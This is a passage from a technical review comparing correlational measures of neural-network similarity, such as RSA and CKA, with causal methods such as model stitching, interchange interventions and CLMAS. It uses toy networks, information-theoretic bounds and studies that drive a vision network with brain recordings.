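The problem becomes extreme when the map can be arbitrarily complex. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with such a map, under fairly weak assumptions, interchange interventions can match any network to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activity and that each possible output can be produced by some state of the layer.

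If every input has its own pattern of activity, an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. It can identify the input from its pattern, compute the value of any variable in the algorithm, and put that value in the coordinates that will be swapped. After the swap, the inverse map can return a state that makes the network give the algorithm's predicted output, even if the network never computes the variable itself.

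Sutter and colleagues also tested this. They repeated the experiment on comparing pairs of objects, in which Geiger and colleagues had found that the first layer matched the proposed program best. With more powerful maps, the differences between layers disappeared, and even networks with random weights reached an IIA of over 80%. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100%, and very small trained models that could not do the task reached 100% or nearly 100%.

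Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, but there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Sutter and colleagues describe a non-linear representation dilemma, in which the map must be complex enough to capture real structure but not so complex that it can create structure the network lacks, and the method provides no way to choose that level of complexity. They also found that as a language model trained, simpler maps were enough to reach perfect IIA. Researchers could therefore report how accuracy rises with the map's complexity, though this requires many more fits and provides no natural threshold for "similar".

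### Remedies and their costs

Low-capacity maps rule out the most extreme cases, but they can miss similarity, as in the failed stitch from T into P. They also offer only limited protection against misleading results. Smith and colleagues' map was a 1×1 convolution, which most researchers consider weak, and it still connected colours to digits.

Direct matching passed Balogh and Jelasity's check within a network every time. It also did well in tests of whether a score tracks lost information. These tests simplified a layer step by step and compared each measure with the accuracy of a linear probe. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.92 for stitching with direct matching and 0.72 for linear CKA, though another correlational measure did better for transformers. The drawback of direct matching is again that it can miss similarity. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiments, maps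 fitted to reproduce the natural activity could not reach high accuracy even after 30 rounds of training, while maps trained on the task loss reached it in four.

Matching the later layers as well is a compromise. In *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, an earlier version of their work on grounding functional similarity, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) match every layer up to the second-to-last. They leave out the output so that the map can't exploit quirks in the final decision. To test this, they added small markers that neither network had seen to the images used to fit the map, with a different marker for each class. The map fitted with task-loss matching learned to use the markers and did worse on clean images, while the maps fitted with direct matching and the new method mostly kept their accuracy.

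Adversarial examples, images with tiny changes designed to fool a network, gave a similar result. Fitting the map to the task on these images gave the stitched network robustness that neither original network had, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images. The other two methods were more stable. Of these, functional latent alignment usually produced more accurate stitched networks than direct matching, but it needs more computation and a choice of how much weight to give each layer. When the networks had little in common, both methods could still exploit the markers' locations.

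The new method also worked better from late layers into early ones than the reverse. Because the method uses no labels, Athanasiadis and colleagues conclude that this asymmetry is a real property of the networks. This gives reason to doubt that unnatural activity, or fitting to the task, fully explains the pattern Hernandez and colleagues found. Activity from late layers may be enough for the receiving network.

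Testing in both directions catches many of these cases, because early activity usually can't replace late activity. Athanasiadis and colleagues accurately identified matching layers within a network by averaging the two directions. However, testing both directions doubles the number of fits, and averaging hides the difference when one network can use the other's activity but not the reverse. Testing both directions also doesn't reliably separate colour from shape, since Smith and colleagues' digit and colour networks could be stitched both ways at some layers.

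Checks for natural activity flag too much, as P's harmless zero shows, which is the opposite weakness to that of low-capacity maps. They also require a lot of computing. Balogh and Jelasity trained 130 detectors and computed about 40,000 maps, and the whole study took more than 1.5 years of computing time on a single graphics processor. It takes less computing to make the map produce natural activity in the first place. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* penalizes distance from the average natural activity with the same values of the relevant variables. In a small artificial task, a version that used only this penalty reduced the distance to natural activity from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99. However, the researcher must already know which variables matter, and activity that is closer to natural can still activate a hidden pathway.

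All these remedies can fail at once if the inputs don't separate the features. On the four inputs where a = b, P's activity is (a, 3a). The map that turns x into (x, 3x) reproduces this activity exactly from a source that stores only b. The map is linear and has rank 1, and direct matching gives an R² of 1. All later activity matches, every state is natural for P, and stitching also works in the other direction. Only inputs where a and b differ can show that the source lacks a.

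In the later version of their work, Athanasiadis and colleagues say this failure occurs because ordinary stitching ignores invariances, the changes to an input that leave a network's activity the same. Changing a digit's shape should have little effect on the activity of a network that sorts by colour, but a large effect on one that sorts by shape. They therefore propose a form of stitching that takes invariances into account. A simpler precaution is to fit the map on the usual images and test it on images where the suspected cues conflict, but this works only for cues the researcher has thought of and can change separately.

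## Under what conditions do the two kinds of measure agree?

A perfect correlational score guarantees a perfect stitch if the score implies that a permitted stitching map can reconstruct each layer's activity exactly from the other's. Trained networks rarely allow exact reconstruction, so in practice we need to know how far they can fall short before the measures disagree. Almudévar and Ortega study this question by expressing both kinds of measure in terms of usable information.

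### Usable information

Ordinary information theory counts everything that someone with unlimited computing power could work out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The encrypted text determines the plain text, so both contain the same information about the sender's plans, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted text. They therefore measure information relative to a predictive family V, the set of predictors the reader may use.

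For a representation Z and a correct answer Y, the lowest average loss that the family can reach is

H_V(Y | Z) = min E[−log f[Z](Y)],

where the minimum runs over all predictors f in V, and f[Z](Y) is the probability that f gives to the correct answer. Usable information is the amount by which seeing Z lowers this loss:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z),

where ∅ means predicting without seeing Z.

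Networks P and T show that the usable information in a layer depends on the family of classifiers allowed to read it. P's layer is (a, 3b), T's is (ac, c, 3b), and both networks output a. A classifier that sees neither layer can only guess a, with a loss of 1 bit. If the family contains only linear classifiers, P's layer provides 1 bit of usable information about a and T's provides none. A linear classifier can still identify a correctly on six of T's eight inputs, but this loss penalises confident errors, and the penalties outweigh the gains. If the family also contains classifiers with a hidden layer, T's layer provides 1 bit too. Computation can also create usable information. T's readout does this by multiplying the layer's first two units to get a, which a linear classifier can then use.

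The answer Y can also be another layer's activity. Xu and colleagues show that for linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, usable information equals R² times the variance of Y. Linear regression from one layer to another therefore measures usable information about the receiving layer's activity, while stitching measures usable information about the task.

### The stitching penalty as missing information

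Let Z₁ be the source activity, Z₂ the receiving network's own activity and h₂ its readout. Almudévar and Ortega define a family that contains h₂ applied to Z₂, and h₂ applied to Z₁ after any permitted stitching map. For this family they prove that

I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = max(0, L_stitch − L₂),

where L_stitch is the lowest loss that any permitted map achieves and L₂ is the receiving network's own loss. The left side is the usable information that Z₂ adds for a reader who already has Z₁. If the receiving network's loss is 0.20 bits and the best stitched network's is 0.35, Z₂ adds 0.15 bits.

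This result depends heavily on the choice of family. A predictor in it may read Z₁ or Z₂ but can't combine them. Suppose the task is to output the majority value of three bits, a, b and c. If one network's layer stores only a and another's stores only b, the best either can do is output its stored value, which is right on six of the eight inputs. Passing a unchanged into the second network, or b into the first, is also right on six, so the penalty is zero in both directions.

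Yet CKA between the two layers is 0, and the two layers together predict the answer better than either does alone. Knowing a leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the answer, and knowing both a and b leaves 0.5. Almudévar and Ortega claim that with ideal readouts, perfect stitching in both directions implies that neither layer adds any information about the task to the other. They infer this from the equal losses, but the majority task is a counterexample. The inference is valid if the stitched networks have zero loss, because then no uncertainty about the answer remains for the other layer to reduce.

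### Exact reconstruction

The proof that reconstruction guarantees stitching is short. Suppose a permitted map ψ turns the source activity exactly into the receiving activity, so Z₂ = ψ(Z₁). With ψ as the stitching map, the stitched network outputs

h₂(ψ(Z₁)) = h₂(Z₂),

which is the receiving network's own output on every input. If a permitted map also works in reverse, so does the reverse stitch. The argument doesn't mention a task, so it holds for every task whose answer depends only on the input.

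Almudévar and Ortega's results assume that the encoders, which turn inputs into activity, are deterministic, because no map could reproduce random variation in the receiving layer. The family of permitted stitching maps must also be closed under composition, so that applying two permitted maps in a row counts as one permitted map. Affine maps and rotations satisfy this, but networks with exactly one hidden layer do not. The stitching map followed by the receiving network's readout must also count as a permitted predictor. The versions of the results that use ordinary information further assume that the readout is the best possible one and that the stitching map can take any form.

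Perfect stitching, however, does not imply high correlational similarity. For example, suppose the layers of networks P and R are (a, 3b) and (a, 3c). The networks stitch perfectly in both directions, but the best affine map between the layers explains only 10% of either layer's variance.

The permitted maps also affect the score. For the layers (a, 3b) and (3a, b), linear CKA is 0.22, and the share of one layer's variance that the best map reproduces from the other is as follows:

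| Permitted maps | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 0.20 |
| The same, with one overall change of scale | 0.36 |
| Affine maps | 1.00 |

Only an affine map can undo the stretching that lowers the other scores.

Almudévar and Ortega prove a similar result for related tasks. If two layers stitch perfectly for a detailed task, they also stitch perfectly for any coarser version of it, since a network that correctly names a dog's breed also identifies it as a dog. The most detailed task is reconstructing the input. As a task requires more of the input, fewer features can be nuisance features, and stitching comes closer to testing the whole representation. For example, if P and R had to output a, b and c, neither could leave out b or c.

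### When reconstruction is not exact

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* gives an upper limit on the stitching error for imperfect reconstruction. It assumes a linear stitching map, squared error, and a receiving readout that magnifies differences in activity by at most a factor κ. If E_stitch is the best stitched network's error and E₂ is the receiving network's own, the limit is equivalent to

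√E_stitch ≤ √E₂ + κ√A.

Here A is the variance in the receiving activity that a linear regression on the source activity does not explain. The proof uses the regression map as the stitching map. The map's errors pass through the readout, which can magnify them by a factor of at most κ.

With P as the receiving network, E₂ = 0 and κ = 1, so the limit on the error is simply A:

| Source layer | Linear CKA with P | Limit on squared error | Lowest squared error possible |
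|---|---|---|---|
| (3a, b) | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| T's layer | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| R's layer | 0.01 | 9 | 0 |

P would get an error of 1 by outputting 0 for every input. The bound is exact for T and far too high for R, whose missing feature doesn't affect P's readout. The bound depends on the regression residual A, not the CKA score, although the paper describes it as a bound by kernel alignment. If P and T stored 10b instead of 3b, their CKA would rise above 0.999, but the error from T into P would stay at 1. Unless the variance of nuisance features is limited, no CKA score below 1 guarantees a good linear stitch.

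In a deep network, κ can be very large because each remaining layer may magnify errors further. The bound is then too loose to predict accuracy, but it still identifies a condition for agreement, that the later layers do not magnify the reconstruction error much. When the readout is linear, the paper shows that the best stitched network has the same error as the source network, so the bound matters mainly for stitches at intermediate layers.

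### Tests on 12,459 pairs of layers

Almudévar and Ortega tested their results on 58 trained image classifiers with 14 architectures. They compared 314 pairs of networks at 12,459 pairs of layers. Of these layer pairs, 2,205 were in fully connected networks and the rest were in convolutional ones. They did not stitch one type to the other or include any transformers. Their stitching score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiving network's own accuracy.

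For each pair of layers, they compared the scores in the two directions. The distribution of differences peaked at zero, probably because adjacent layers are nearly identical, but many differences were large. They attribute the asymmetry to lost information, because a network's own layers turn early activity into late activity, but nothing can restore what those layers discard. But with weak maps the asymmetry can be reversed, as in Hernandez and colleagues' experiments, because a 1×1 convolution can't compute what several missing layers would.

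They then compared standard similarity measures with the share of variance that a rotation and a single rescaling can reproduce. The R² between this share and CKA was 0.937, compared with 0.912 for RSA and 0.650 for SVCCA, an older measure that keeps only the directions with the most variance. These figures cover only fully connected networks, because a 1×1 convolution preserves positions in an image and CKA and RSA do not.

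The value 0.937 measures agreement between CKA and the reconstruction score, not between CKA and stitching. The reconstruction score is itself correlational, because it comes from recordings and doesn't involve running a stitched network. The result shows that CKA and RSA are good proxies for one kind of reconstruction in these networks.

In a separate test comparing reconstruction with stitching, Almudévar and Ortega calculated how often the stitching score exceeded 0.95 at each level of reconstruction. This share approached 100% as reconstruction became perfect, whether they allowed rotations, rotations with scaling, or affine maps. Many layers with poor reconstruction also stitched well. Both findings fit the theory, which guarantees successful stitching only when reconstruction is perfect. For example, an affine map from T could reproduce 90% of P's variance and still miss the only feature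 P uses.

The last test used networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes that fall into 20 broader groups. New linear readouts were fitted for the 20 groups without retraining the networks, and the same layers were stitched for both tasks. The score for the broad groups was almost always at least as high as for the detailed classes. The paper attributes the rare exceptions, which occurred where both scores were high, to noise in the fitting. This result goes somewhat beyond the theorem, which covers only perfect stitches and merges the classes in the original output instead of using a new readout.

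All the networks were supervised image classifiers, so the results may not carry over to transformers or language models.

### Agreement averaged over tasks

CKA can also disagree with a particular stitch because it averages over tasks that neither network performs. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, make this precise. Choose a target, which is a list z with one number per input, and fit the best linear readout of it from each layer, with a penalty on large weights. Up to a constant factor, the agreement between the two readouts' outputs is

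zᵀKLz,

where K and L are the layers' centred tables of dot products. Linear CKA is the average of this agreement over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, scaled so that the maximum is 1.

The eight inputs allow seven uncorrelated yes-or-no targets: a, b, c and their products. Only two of them contribute to the CKA scores of P with R and with T:

| Target | Agreement between P and R | Agreement between P and T |
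|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 81 |
| The other five | 0 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Stitching into P works from R and fails from T. Agreement on a alone would also have ranked R above T, but the average ranks T above R because b contributes so much to it.

Harvey and colleagues suggest that measuring how well two networks agree on one chosen target may suit comparisons that test a specific hypothesis. This score would still be correlational, since it is computed from recordings and a target without using the later layers. It also would not show that stitching P into T succeeds, because it is symmetric and assumes a linear readout, while T's readout multiplies two units.

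A small Procrustes distance, the mismatch left after the best rotation, guarantees that the readouts from two layers are similar on average across targets. The reverse holds only for layers whose variance lies in a few directions. Even then, readouts that are similar on average could differ greatly on the one target the network was trained for.

### Predicting good stitches

If correlational measures agreed closely with stitching, researchers could use them to choose where to stitch. Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, tested this for a practical purpose: joining a small, fast network to a larger, more accurate one to get networks of intermediate cost. They used Swin, a family of vision transformers. After finding that stitches from the smallest model directly into the largest worked well, they checked how many of these stitch points each score would have selected:

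| Score | Share of stitch points recovered |
|---|---|
| CKA | 5.5% |
| Residual of the best linear fit | 33.3% |
| Earlier rule of thumb based on block position | 61.1% |
| New score based on predicted classes | 88.9% |

The percentages match fractions of 18, so CKA probably found 1 of 18 stitch points and the new score found 16. The residual of the linear fit, which is the same kind of quantity as A in the bound, also did poorly.

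To compute the new score, Sanyal and colleagues train a linear probe on each block of layers to predict the image's class. They use KL divergence to measure how far the probabilities predicted from the source block are from those predicted from the receiving block. They divide this by how much the receiving network's next block changes the predictions. They assume that a block that normally changes the predictions a lot can also correct a mismatch. A low score means that the stitch is promising.

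Across candidate stitches, this score had a correlation of 0.84 with the loss of accuracy, compared with 0.28 for CKA. Computing CKA separately within each class and averaging the results raised it to 0.51. Training the probes on shuffled labels lowered the new score's correlation to 0.19. (A useful similarity score should have a negative correlation with lost accuracy, so the figures for CKA are presumably sizes without signs.)

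The new score doesn't write activity into a running network, so it is correlational too. Its success suggests that CKA disagrees with stitching largely because it doesn't take the task into account, and that a correlational measure can agree with stitching much better if it uses labels. However, Sanyal and colleagues measured accuracy after training the stitched networks for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Their results show which stitched networks can be trained to perform well, which is a weaker condition than performing well with frozen layers.

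These results are consistent with Almudévar and Ortega's tests, where the success rate was high when reconstruction was close to perfect. Choosing a stitch means ranking imperfect candidates, and among those a large nuisance feature can easily outweigh a small difference in what the task needs.

### Hard tasks and minimal networks

If a task is hard enough to need everything a layer stores, the layer has no nuisance features that could make the measures disagree. *Contravariance Theory* develops this idea for networks with common nonlinearities such as the ReLU. It proves that if affine maps exactly relate two networks' activity at two adjacent layers, then every unit the task uses in the earlier layer of one network has its own counterpart in the other, up to a change of scale.

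The proof for ReLU networks relies on the kink in each unit's response, the point where its output stops being zero. An affine map can't remove a kink, so if the next layers also match, the kinks in the two networks must coincide. If the task requires a network to use at least m units, and the first network's layer has d units, then at least m/d of that layer's units must have a counterpart in the second network. For example, if the task needs 60 units and the layer has 80, at least 75% of the layer's units must have a counterpart.

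A second set of theorems shows that, for minimal networks on a sufficiently hard task, an affine match at the last layer implies affine matches at all earlier layers. The paper concludes that the choice of similarity measure matters less for hard tasks.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, P is not minimal, because it stores a feature it never uses, and large trained networks may not be minimal either. Braun and colleagues' theory shows that pressure to be robust to noise in the weights would push them toward minimality. Second, the theorem allows changes of scale, and CKA is sensitive to scale. For example, the layers (a, 10b) and (10a, b) differ only in the scale of their units, but their CKA is only 0.02.

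### One representation with two readouts

Two networks may compute different functions even when correlational measures and stitching both give their layers perfect scores. Suppose network U has the same layer as P, (a, 3b), but outputs b where P outputs a. RSA and CKA between the layers are both 1. Stitching is also perfect in both directions with the identity map, which leaves the activity unchanged. U outputs b correctly on all eight inputs when given P's activity, and P outputs a correctly when given U's. Yet P and U give the same output on only four of the eight inputs.

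This fits the theory, because each stitch tests only whether the source layer contains what the receiving readout needs, and both layers contain a and b. Developers create such pairs whenever they freeze a pretrained network and train two different classifiers on top of it.

Bertram and colleagues stress that RSA and CKA were never meant to establish that two networks share a mechanism. Successful stitching doesn't establish this for P and U either. Comparing the networks' ordinary outputs immediately shows the difference between them. So does swapping *a* between two runs of the same network, which can change P's output but never U's. Comparing later layers would also help, since CKA between the two outputs is 0.

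The table lists the conditions that favour agreement between correlational measures and stitching, along with one for interpreting that agreement.

| Condition | Why it matters | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted maps reconstruct each layer exactly from the other | The stitched network repeats the receiving network's output | A small missing feature that the readout uses, as from T into P |
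| The correlational measure ignores the same changes as the stitching map | Both treat the same layers as equivalent | Stretching, as between (a, 3b) and (3a, b) |
| The layers store little that the task doesn't need | Comparing all the activity is then close to comparing the used activity | Different nuisance features, as in P and R |
| The needed features have a large share of the variance | CKA and RSA give them enough weight | A large shared nuisance feature, as in P and T |
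| Later layers don't magnify small errors | A nearly exact reconstruction gives nearly the right output | A readout that is very sensitive to the missing activity |
| The inputs vary the relevant features separately | Neither measure can mistake one feature for another | Confounded inputs, such as images where a pixel's position indicates the class |
| Stitching works in both directions | A symmetric score can't represent a one-way success | A source that has already done work the receiving readout still has to do, as from P into T |
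| Both networks use the layer for the same task | Agreement about the layer then says more about the whole computation | Different readouts, as in P and U |

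## Which kind of measure better captures shared computation?

When RSA and stitching disagree about a pair of networks, a researcher who wants to know whether the networks compute the same thing has to decide which result to trust. Grant and Sexton and Love argue for intervention, although neither would give up recordings. Put together from their papers, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

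1. Computation is what activity does. Two networks share a computation if their activity plays the same part in producing their output.
2. Recordings do not show what activity does.
3. So a claim of shared computation needs evidence from an intervention.

### Is computation what activity does?

Sexton and Love support the first premise by noting that much of the variation in activity across the cortex is unrelated to the task under study, and that some of it may correlate with behaviour without causing it. A brain region and a network layer could therefore correlate well while playing different roles in object recognition.

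One objection is that unused activity can matter later. Lampinen and colleagues point out that biases in what a system represents can bias what it learns next. P's second unit does nothing for its current task, but if someone retrained P to output b, the feature would already be there. A defender of the premise can reply that the retrained network performs a different computation, which a researcher could test separately. This reply works, but it means that an exchange between the current networks shows little about what they could easily be retrained to do.

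Another objection to the premise is that an exchange tests only what the later layers do with some activity, not how the earlier layers produced it. P stores a directly, while T stores ac and c and multiplies them to get a. A researcher who compares P's layer with T's output finds a in both and can exchange it perfectly, even though the networks produced it differently. To detect the difference, she would have to repeat the exchange at the earlier cut, where the affine map from T into P fails. So the premise is defensible if "what activity does" covers the whole path from input to output, but testing that requires interventions at more than one layer.

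### What recordings leave open

The second premise is true of RSA and CKA, since neither formula includes the readout. But a critic could blame the formulas rather than the recordings. If a researcher records P's output along with its layer on all eight inputs, she will see that the output always equals the first unit and is unrelated to the second. In an artificial network, she can also look up the weights and see, without any swap, that the second unit has no effect because P's readout gives it a weight of zero.

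Recording the output works here because a and b vary independently. On the four inputs where a = b, both units track the output perfectly, and only changing one of them would show which one the output depends on. Natural images contain many such confounds. A better objection is that one could read the weights instead, but that amounts to calculating the result of an intervention. When many nonlinear layers follow the cut, running the altered network is the practical way to get that result.

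Braun and colleagues' work on linear networks raises a more theoretical objection. If two networks are under the same norm constraint and store nothing they don't need, different similarity tables do imply different functions, so a researcher can learn something from recordings about what the activity is for. But the researcher must first know that the networks meet these conditions, and to say that a layer stores nothing unnecessary is already to make a claim about what its activity does.

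### Does the evidence have to come from an intervention?

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if interventions alone can provide the missing evidence. Astronomers can't move planets, but they know what keeps planets in orbit because they have many observations and a theory that leaves few alternative explanations. A researcher comparing networks can likewise vary the inputs so that the suspected features no longer vary together, as counterfactual RSA does. But nobody has a comparable theory of trained networks, so she rarely knows when she has ruled out enough alternatives.

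Interventions also leave other explanations open. A weak map can connect a network that recognises colours to one that recognises digits, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that an altered state can have its effect through a pathway that natural activity never uses. Even a series of successful interventions may miss part of the mechanism if researchers used correlational tools to choose what to alter. To reduce this risk, Lampinen and colleagues suggest describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible. In their network, which answers an easy and a hard question, a researcher who checked both answers would quickly find that the activity with the most variance doesn't control the answer to the hard one, and would know to keep looking. A complete description is much harder to produce for an animal, whose range of behaviour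 is far larger.

The defender's best reply is that the argument's conclusion is only that intervention is necessary. That seems right about what "shared computation" means, since saying that two networks share a computation is saying something about what would happen if their activity changed. But interventions aren't always better evidence than recordings. A careful RSA study with well-separated features can be more informative than a stitch whose map was fitted to confounded images.

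### The case for correlational measures

The most obvious advantage of correlational measures is that researchers can use them without altering activity in either system. Kriegeskorte and colleagues could not otherwise have made their early comparison of people with monkeys. RSA and CKA also don't require fitting a map between the systems, so they avoid the risk that the fit fails or that the map performs the task itself. But researchers still have to choose among variants of the formula, and the choice can greatly change the score.

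Correlational measures also don't depend on a single task. For a brain region that serves many purposes, CKA's average over many possible readouts may be more relevant than one network's ability to name objects. Sexton and Love partly agree, as they suspect that a region's function will become clear only from several tasks, together with the activity of the regions it connects to. When they fed a vision network activity from the fusiform face area, which is known for responding to faces, the network recognised ordinary objects about as well as it did with activity from a region associated with object shape.

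A correlational measure can also detect content that nobody thought to test. For an interchange intervention, researchers need a hypothesis about what to swap, and stitching only detects what the receiving network uses. But features with little variance barely affect a correlational score. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that produce strong signals and neglect others that matter just as much.

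How much these limits matter depends on why networks and brains so often look alike. Lampinen and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that all these systems strongly represent the same easy features, which dominate every comparison. This would account for earlier findings that very different network architectures match brain activity about equally well. The other, more optimistic, explanation is that learning systems can find and efficiently compute only a few solutions. Geometry would then be a good guide to computation in practice, even though it could fail in principle.

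In *Brain hierarchy score*, Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021) measured how closely the order of a network's layers corresponds to the order of the human visual areas, by predicting each system's activity from the other's. Across 29 pretrained networks, those that were better at recognising images had lower scores. This seems to conflict with the optimistic explanation, because if good solutions were few and the brain used one of them, better networks should look more like the brain. But the score concerns the order of processing stages, so a strong network might still share many features with the brain and have them at different depths.

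### Driving a vision network with brain recordings

Causal measures are hard to apply to brains because researchers can record from brains far more easily than they can control them. Sexton and Love avoided this problem by intervening only on the network. They were questioning a well-known correlational result, which the review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* traces to early studies of the visual system. In those studies, from the first layer to the last, the brain area that each layer explained best shifted from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, towards the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

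They used VGG-16 and three existing sets of recordings. Two were brain scans of people looking at photographs, with 1,916 images in one set and 1,200 in the other. The third came from electrodes in two macaques, in IT and in V4, an earlier visual area. For each brain region and layer, they used direct matching, fitting a linear map from the recordings to VGG-16's activity on the same images. They then fed mapped recordings for new images into the layer, with no image as input, and examined the network's output. For the human data, they scored how reliably the network gave a category a higher probability for images in that category than for other images. The images shown to the monkeys didn't fit the network's categories, so they compared the output from the mapped recordings with the network's usual output for the same image.

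Every region, even V1, drove the network best through a late layer. A conventional analysis of the same monkey recordings, based on shared variance, showed the usual shift from early to late layers. Fitting the map to the correct labels instead of to VGG-16's activity gave a similar pattern with lower accuracy.

Sexton and Love attribute the difference to feedback. Most activity in an early area would reflect simple properties of the image, but a small part would carry category information sent back from later areas. Shared variance would mostly reflect the first part, while the network's decision would reflect the second. To test this, they divided the monkey recordings into 10-millisecond steps and used Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one area's signal helps to predict the other's. V4 predicted IT first when the signal was raw firing rates, but IT predicted V4 first when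 it was the ability to drive VGG-16, as the feedback account requires. Despite its name, Granger causality relies on recordings alone, so this part of the case for feedback is correlational.

There is a duller explanation for the late-layer advantage, which is that the recordings were too coarse for early layers. An early layer holds a great deal of fine detail about an image, and a brain scan blurs the activity of many neurons together. A late layer mostly needs the category, which survives the blurring. Sexton and Love have three replies:

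- Data that can't supply a layer's state can't support a claim that the region corresponds to that layer.
- When they added random noise to VGG-16's activity, the later layers reduced it, so early errors don't necessarily grow.
- When they replaced the brain data with the images' own pixels, compressed to 1,200 numbers, the earliest layers worked best, so the method has no built-in preference for late ones.

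These replies only partly answer the critic. The first is a sound rule of evidence, but it means that the failure may be due to the recording rather than the region. A perfect recording of V1 might drive an early layer very well. The noise test may be too mild, because independent noise in many units can average out, whereas a fitted map tends to lose the same details in every image. As for the pixels, Sexton and Love themselves say that early layers do better than late ones given enough data, which is close to the critic's claim.

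The success with late layers is easier to interpret. Standard classifiers trained directly on the human recordings performed at chance, probably because each category had so few images (two in one of the datasets). Fitting the map to VGG-16's activity let it learn from all the images together. The map also worked for categories left out of the fitting, so it did more than send each known category to a pattern that produced the right answer.

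Sexton and Love showed that recordings from early areas contain information about object categories that a neural network can use. They didn't show that the brain uses this information, or that V1 functions like a late layer. Some of the information may come from differences in colour and layout between categories rather than from feedback. The images shown to the monkeys varied the position and orientation of the objects, which makes such cues less useful, but those recordings didn't include V1. To find out what information the brain uses, researchers would have to change the activity in these areas.

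### How close should a model come to a brain?

Researchers also need to decide how much similarity is enough. Feather, Khosla, Murty and Nayebi (2025) address this in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. Lampinen and colleagues describe the paper as an explicit call to study how well models match the brain in representation as well as behaviour, while Grant lists it among the calls for causal methods, so both sides find support in it.

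Requiring both kinds of match is stricter than requiring only one, but it would still give the wrong result for the example networks. P and T would pass, although P can't run on T's activity, and P and R would fail because of features that neither network uses.

The similarity between two people's brains is also an unreliable benchmark, because each brain may represent some useful features in its own way. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of language comprehension in which people shared a few important dimensions of brain activity, but most of the reliable variation in each person's activity lay outside those dimensions.

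### Learning an exchange from recordings

Grant recommends using causal measures alongside correlational ones, and Sexton and Love also present their method as a complement. The argument for combining them is that each kind of evidence can correct the other. Direct matching, the form of stitching that Balogh and Jelasity prefer, already combines the two, because it fits a map to recorded activations and then tests it by intervention.

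Grant's hybrid, CLMAS, is a variant of MAS for cases where a researcher can record one system's activity but not change it. Ordinary MAS trains its maps on the behaviour of both networks after a swap. If one of them is a brain, half of that training signal is missing. CLMAS replaces the missing half with a "counterfactual latent", a recording of that system in the state that the swap should produce.

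Suppose the inaccessible network holds a count of 3 and the researcher wants to give it a count of 5. She can't write in the 5 and check whether the network responds five times, but she can search her recordings for a moment when it held a count of 5 without intervention. She then trains the maps so that the calculated result of the swap comes close to that recording. For swaps into the network she can control, she trains the maps on behaviour as usual.

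Unlike direct matching, this requires the recording to agree with the intended state only in the variables that matter. Suppose both networks are copies of P and the maps may exchange one coordinate. For each swap, the researcher picks a recording with the right a and an unrelated b. If the maps exchange a, the average squared distance from the recording is 18, all of it due to b. If they exchange b, the distance is 20, because b is no closer and a is now wrong half the time. Training would therefore move the maps towards a, while direct matching with one coordinate would keep b. The gap is small, though, so with large nuisance features the researcher would need many recordings to detect it.

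Grant tested CLMAS on pairs of GRUs that had learned to count. He treated one network in each pair as inaccessible during training, then tested the maps by writing activity into it. In that direction, CLMAS did better than both stitching trained on behaviour in the other direction and a rotation fitted directly to the recordings. It also matched ordinary MAS in the accessible direction. Grant expects a larger benefit when more of the inaccessible network's activity varies without affecting its behaviour, which should be common in brains.

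The test was somewhat easier than one on a real brain would be. Grant chose which training step to report using the score in the inaccessible direction, which a researcher without access could not compute. He also knew which variables mattered, whereas a neuroscientist would need a hypothesis about them to pick the right recordings.

A more fundamental limit is that CLMAS alone can't establish whether the exchanged activity drives the inaccessible system's behaviour or merely accompanies it, because testing this requires changing activity in that system. Grant acknowledges this and sees the method as a way to save effort. Researchers would record from the brain and train the maps first, then stimulate neurons only for the final test, for example with optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons. He has not yet tried the method on a biological system.

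### Does a perfect exchange identify one algorithm?

Even if a researcher had full access to both networks and every exchange succeeded, she might not know which algorithm they share. For example, suppose network G takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and outputs yes if exactly one of them is 1. Its layer has two units. The first is 1 if at least one input is 1, and the second is 1 only if both are. G outputs yes if the first unit is larger than the second.

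One program for this task computes "x or y" and "x and y" separately, then answers yes if the first is true and the second false. Swapping either of G's units between any two inputs always gives the output this program predicts. A second program computes the answer by this layer and then only copies it. If the researcher swaps the difference between the units and leaves their sum alone, the output is always the correct answer for the source input, as this program predicts. Both programs have an IIA of 1 in the same layer, but only the second implies that the network has finished the task there.

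*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found the same ambiguity in trained networks. It examined whether a fixed behaviour has only one explanation that passes the usual tests. Explanations at different levels of detail can both be true, so the paper focused on conflicts between explanations of the same kind, which involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

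In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of three units learned the task that G performs. The researchers searched every subset of units for the intermediate variables of two candidate programs, and found perfect matches for each program in several places. They then worked in the opposite direction, looking for parts of the network that could do the task without the rest. They found many, and each had several consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates.

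These networks are tiny, and a task with four possible inputs allows only 16 ordered pairs for a swap. A harder task would rule out more programs, but it would also come with a larger network that has more places to find a match, so the ambiguity might not disappear. The small scale let the researchers check every candidate, so the multiple explanations can't be an accident of how they searched.

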